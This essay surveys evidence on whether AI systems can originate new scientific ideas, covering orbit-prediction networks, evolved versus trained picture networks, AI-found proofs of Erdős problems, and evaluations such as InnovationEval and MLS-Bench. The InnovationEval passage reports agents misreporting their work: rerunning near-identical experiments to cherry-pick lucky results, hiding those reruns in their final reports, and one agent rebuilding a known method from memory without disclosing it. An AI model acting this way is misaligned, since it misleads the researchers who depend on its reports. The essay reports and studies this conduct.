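Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the fault lay in how the orbit network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each one as a separate word, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

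What the networks learned then depended on how much of the orbit they could see. With 100 past positions, the measurements of the ellipse were almost perfectly readable from their activity, as in Kepler's account. With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable instead. There is a simple reason for this. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

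and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the next one without calculating something like the force.

The reply shows that the original failure came partly from the set-up and that networks of this kind can represent the relevant quantities, but it doesn't show that they discover Newton's law unaided. The researchers chose two positions because they knew the form of Newton's equations. Every sun in their data had the same mass, so the networks never had to learn how force depends on it. The researchers also only read the force out of the networks, and didn't change it to see whether the predictions changed.

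The networks that saw 100 positions predicted further ahead more accurately than those that saw two. Training for accuracy therefore favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. This supports Zahavy's argument that reducing prediction error would have done little to push a learning system towards general relativity. It also suggests that networks benefit from learning a deeper law only when they train on varied problems, not just more orbits.

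### A skull drawn in two ways

The networks described so far all learned by gradient descent. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared this method with evolution in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Every unit inside the network also produces a value at each point, so researchers can display a unit's values as a picture and see how the network builds up the final image.

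The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. The networks started small and occasionally gained new units and connections. Visitors had no overall target and followed whatever looked interesting. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same structure as the evolved skull network, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two skulls looked identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make an eye wink. The network trained by gradient descent had no symmetrical pattern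 until its final layer, and changing its weights only distorted the picture.

Here, the evolved network had reusable parts, while the network trained by gradient descent was a patchwork of tricks. Critics usually say that evolution produces the patchwork, as Holloway did of AutoML-Zero, and engineers generally prefer gradient descent for training large networks. The skull's ancestry suggests a reason for the result. Its ancestors became symmetrical before they resembled a face, so the skull inherited symmetry as a basis for everything added later. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that process favored drawing the two sides with the same machinery.

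The comparison doesn't show that evolution is the better method in general, and Kumar and colleagues say they aren't claiming that. They analysed a few small networks in detail, and people selected the parents. Some of the knowledge that the search seemed to discover came from visitors who liked symmetrical pictures. An earlier experiment used the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human selection, and it produced bloated networks. The open-ended search may therefore have mattered more than evolution, as with novelty search in the maze.

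It is harder to tell whether large language models have the same defect. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same kind of sum wrong when it involved chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either a single method of adding or enough separate ones to cover both cases. Kumar and colleagues count the two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition as further evidence of a patchwork, although the model also uses one of those paths for journal references, so that path is at least partly reusable.

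Li and Webb's results give some reason to expect more varied data to help. The skull network trained by gradient descent learned from only one picture, whereas a language model is trained on addition in many settings, which makes a shared method more useful. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a network's concepts in this way. They still worry about the frontiers of knowledge, where examples are few and a network may have only fragments of the concepts it needs.

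## Tests of whether AI can originate new ideas

Researchers at the frontiers of knowledge answer existing questions and also come up with new questions and concepts. AI systems answered a great many existing questions in 2026, but there is much less evidence about whether they can originate questions and concepts themselves.

Mathematicians often value posing a question more than solving it. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues recall in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) that Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, held this view. The system they built at Google DeepMind leaves the final choice of question to its user. An agent discusses the project with the mathematician and drafts a research question and goals, which the mathematician edits and approves. Other agents search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs only after this approval.

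In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) writes that one of his two best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. A machine given those preliminaries and the theorem's statement might have proved it easily, but Bessis would already have done most of the inventing.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. A row of points gives *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

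Erdős did better by changing the scale of the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, consider the distance √65. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point well inside the grid has 16 others at that distance, which makes about 8*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all those distances into 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur in even more directions, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*, as

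*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

for some constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the same would be true of any arrangement.

OpenAI (2026) reports that the model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs, where *δ* is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. According to The Decoder, this means that each time the number of points doubles, the number of pairs doubles and then grows by about another 1%. The best proven upper limit is much higher, roughly *n*^(4/3), so nobody yet knows the true maximum.

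The method extends Erdős's. If *i* is the square root of −1, each grid point is a number such as 4 + 7*i*, called a Gaussian integer. Among these numbers 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Combining the factors in different ways gives different points at the same distance from zero:

(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*.

The new proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, which have more symmetries and can therefore produce many more pairs. But the number of pairs falls as a quantity called the root discriminant rises, which it usually does in larger systems. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of ever larger number systems whose root discriminants stay below a fixed limit. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s that such towers exist.

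*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) traces the disproof's crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to three sets of earlier number theorists. The new step was applying them to distances between points in the plane, where number theorists had not expected them to matter.

OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. It had no special training for mathematics and no harness for searching through proof strategies, and OpenAI gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* shows the model working out what the conjecture claims and comparing that with Erdős's construction, but the document is an edited summary. The newsletter Natural 20 points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the prompts, the number of attempts or the computing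 cost. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much searching came before the first success.

### Was the idea new?

The number theorist Arul Shankar credited the OpenAI model with "original ingenious ideas". Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt, who called the proof the first result from an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, asked whether the proof had taught people anything new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes".

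Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the study of networks trained on orbits, considers the result a real conceptual advance, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Nature*. He thinks the model introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. But he also says that it combined ideas from the existing literature, and that Einstein's breakthrough was of a different kind.

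Much good human mathematics also applies known ideas where nobody had thought to try them, so the difference is one of degree. By Cao and Yang's measure, a concept is useful if it helps with other problems, and this one did. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. The conjecture says that a set of numbers can't have both few sums and few products. For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different pairwise sums but 42 different products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than Erdős expected. People made this second connection, as they did with the symmetry in FunSearch's program.

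*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that "recombination" is too weak a description of what such models do. It applies Campbell's theory of creative thought to reinforcement learning with a verifier, and concludes that this training is a real process of variation and selection that can produce new knowledge. It is plausible that the training produces new ways of solving problems, because it rewards solutions, but less plausible that it produces new ways of choosing problems, because the problems are supplied to the model.

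### A dispute over who had the idea

We can be certain that a proof is correct without being certain where its central idea came from. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for a single agent.

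The day before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a related result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, explains that the result concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, and also involved an outside force. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct. According to Live Science, he claims that the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool during the previous two months could not have influenced the model.

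The result is much better evidence of originality if the agents found the method themselves than if they did a huge amount of difficult work using somebody else's. The computer-checked proof doesn't show where the method came from, because it establishes only that the theorem is true.

A later result raises the question of how anyone would recognise a new concept in a machine-checked proof. Pagel (2026) describes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* how Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. He posted four pages of explanation and 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Reading them at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. If the Lean code contains a new idea that would help elsewhere, people will probably need a machine's help to find it.

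### The attempts that failed

Famous successes don't show how often AI systems succeed, because developers try them on many problems and announce the ones they solve. In a test from May 2026 that Quanta Magazine describes, Google DeepMind's most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or about 2.5%. The problems also suited the agent, because most of Erdős's problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do best, and the DeepMind team used only ones that people had already written in formal logic. On the benchmark of mostly unsolved problems from Wang and colleagues, most leading models scored below 10%. These rates will soon be out of date, since OpenAI's Astra had produced ten notable results by August, including solutions to three more Erdős problems.

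It can also be hard to tell whether an answer is new. On Christmas morning in 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto and Price succeeded with a different problem the following January. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. Apparently the model had failed partly because it tended to give up, which is easier to fix than a lack of ability.

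### Physics from old books

Researchers can test for invention more directly by withholding a known discovery from an AI system. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test, in which an AI system would have to rediscover known scientific breakthroughs independently.

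By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and recognized the equivalence of acceleration and gravity, which is the jump Zahavy thinks a language model can't make. An earlier cut-off would better test whether a model can make that jump.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on texts from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Zhang reports that Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop this idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without any grasp of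 how the phenomena were connected.

The failure is weak evidence about machine learning in general because the model was tiny. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it had 3.3 billion weights and a training text of about 22 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, one pass through that text takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. A model of that size would struggle with relativity even if it had been trained on modern textbooks.

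Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion weights that Alec Radford, David Duvenaud, Nick Levine and others trained on English texts from before 1931. As a control, they compared it with a similar model trained on modern text. If both models fail a task, Talkie-1930's failure probably reflects its size or training rather than the missing knowledge. The team also gave Talkie-1930 programming tests, which are useful because hardly anything written before 1931 could have taught it to program.

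But later knowledge got into the training data. Old documents often carry the wrong date, and libraries introduce errors when they digitise them. According to Zhang, the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. A leak like that would invalidate an apparent success, because one misdated physics book could contain the whole theory. Stricter filtering reduces the risk but leaves less text to learn from, and the amount of writing from before 1911 is already limited.

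The questions can also give hints. A physicist in 1900 faced many unexplained observations and could not have known that the photoelectric effect would matter more than most. Asking a model about that effect therefore does some of Einstein's work for it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, has a similar problem. It rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and asks language models to solve them. This method works with any current model, so it avoids the problem of size. But the model may still recognise the discovery, and people who knew the answer chose what to put in the puzzle.

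### Reinventing a training method

A recent discovery makes a cleaner test because existing models finished training before it was published. For Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently discovered way of training language models. In SDPO, the model receives feedback on its attempt, recalculates how likely it would be to write each word given that feedback, and learns to match the revised probabilities. This provides a training signal for every word instead of a single score for the whole attempt.

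Owen and Bye gave two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a strong existing method and asked them to invent something better. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and Owen and Bye did not describe SDPO to either of them. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the two methods after similar training time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older techniques it had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

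Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the luckiest ones. The best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one, so this makes a useless method look like progress. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol's final report did not mention Sol's reruns.

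Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not match SDPO's score either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but did not disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 fell short even when given the paper. An agent that can't make a method work after reading about it could also have a good idea and fail to make it work, so the low scores don't show that ideas were the main thing missing.

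The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because Owen and Bye chose SDPO for its success, while nobody uses human researchers' many failed projects as a standard. A human team with the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours might not have found SDPO either. So far the test covers only this one technique.

### A broader test of new methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent must improve one component of a system, such as the rule that adjusts a network's weights. The agent sees the code of at least three strong human methods. It may change only the relevant component, it can't gain by making the network bigger, and its method has to work in at least three settings.

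On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues combine scores across settings by multiplying them and taking a root, so an agent can't make up for failing in one setting by excelling in the others. For example, a method that scores 80, 80 and 5 in three settings gets about 32, while the ordinary average is 55. The best human methods average 42.6 overall rather than 50 because the best method on one measure isn't always the best on the others.

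| Area | Best human method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 |
| Robotics | 41.7 | 45.6 | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| Time series | 42.8 | 29.8 | 34.7 |

The agents fell short of the best human methods overall but beat them in some areas. They had only 20 actions and three tests per task, whereas the human methods came from full research projects. The models are from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

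Human experts who read the MLS-Bench submissions found that the agents mostly combined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Really new components were rare, and when one appeared, the agent usually didn't explain why it should help. InnovationEval found much the same with stronger models and far more computing, using 3,000 GPU-hours per agent on a single problem. All of MLS-Bench takes about 705 GPU-hours, or five per task.

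More searching didn't solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and let it see results from two of a task's three settings. Its scores on those two held steady or improved, but its score on the hidden one fell. In another experiment, agents had to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computing among trial runs of different sizes, as researchers do when they develop language models. Four of the five models did worse with this freedom than without it. Choosing an informative experiment seems to be a separate skill from proposing a method, and these models were not good at it.

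### Why a verifier makes such a difference

A success rate of 2.5% is very useful when results are easy to check. The developer runs the agent on hundreds of problems and keeps only the valid proofs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found an explicit counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when systems of polynomial equations can be reversed. Anyone with algebra software can check such a counterexample, however long it takes to find.

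A proof written in ordinary prose can be translated into a form that a computer can check. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes an AI system that translated the unit distance proof into 14,831 lines of Lean. The translation assumes two older theorems without proof, and the researchers compared both by hand with the original papers.

In machine learning research, one check can take days of computing and still give a noisy result, so a low success rate wastes much more computing time than it does in mathematics. Models also get more practice at work that is easy to check, because developers train them on problems with verifiers. The strong results in mathematics therefore partly reflect how easy the work is to check, and they may overstate what the same models can do in other fields.

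In physics, an experiment can rule out some theories, but several may still fit the result. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance thought to carry light. They found none. Hendrik Lorentz explained this by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink slightly in the direction of travel. The effect would shorten the Earth by about six centimetres, just enough to hide the signal. Einstein's special relativity has the same formula for the shrinkage but does away with the ether. An automatic check against the data would have passed both theories. Mullainathan suggests also scoring theories on their simplicity and on how much they explain, but someone still has to decide how to weigh these criteria against each other.

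A fair test of new concepts would have to replace the verifier with something slower. One possible design is this:

1. Give AI systems and human researchers the same literature and the same resources, and ask for a new concept or question without stating a problem.
2. Record every attempt and prompt, and search older work for the same ideas.
3. Have other people choose fresh problems without seeing the proposals.
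4. Give each proposal to solvers who don't know where it came from, and compare their results with those of solvers who have no proposal.

The third step matters most because it stops anyone from choosing problems to suit a concept. The test would still miss ideas whose value takes decades to appear, so the organisers would have to repeat the last two steps as new problems came up. Hiding the source of each concept would also keep reputation from influencing the panel. In 1905, a panel that knew Lorentz was a Nobel laureate and Einstein a patent clerk might have chosen Lorentz's ether theory over special relativity.
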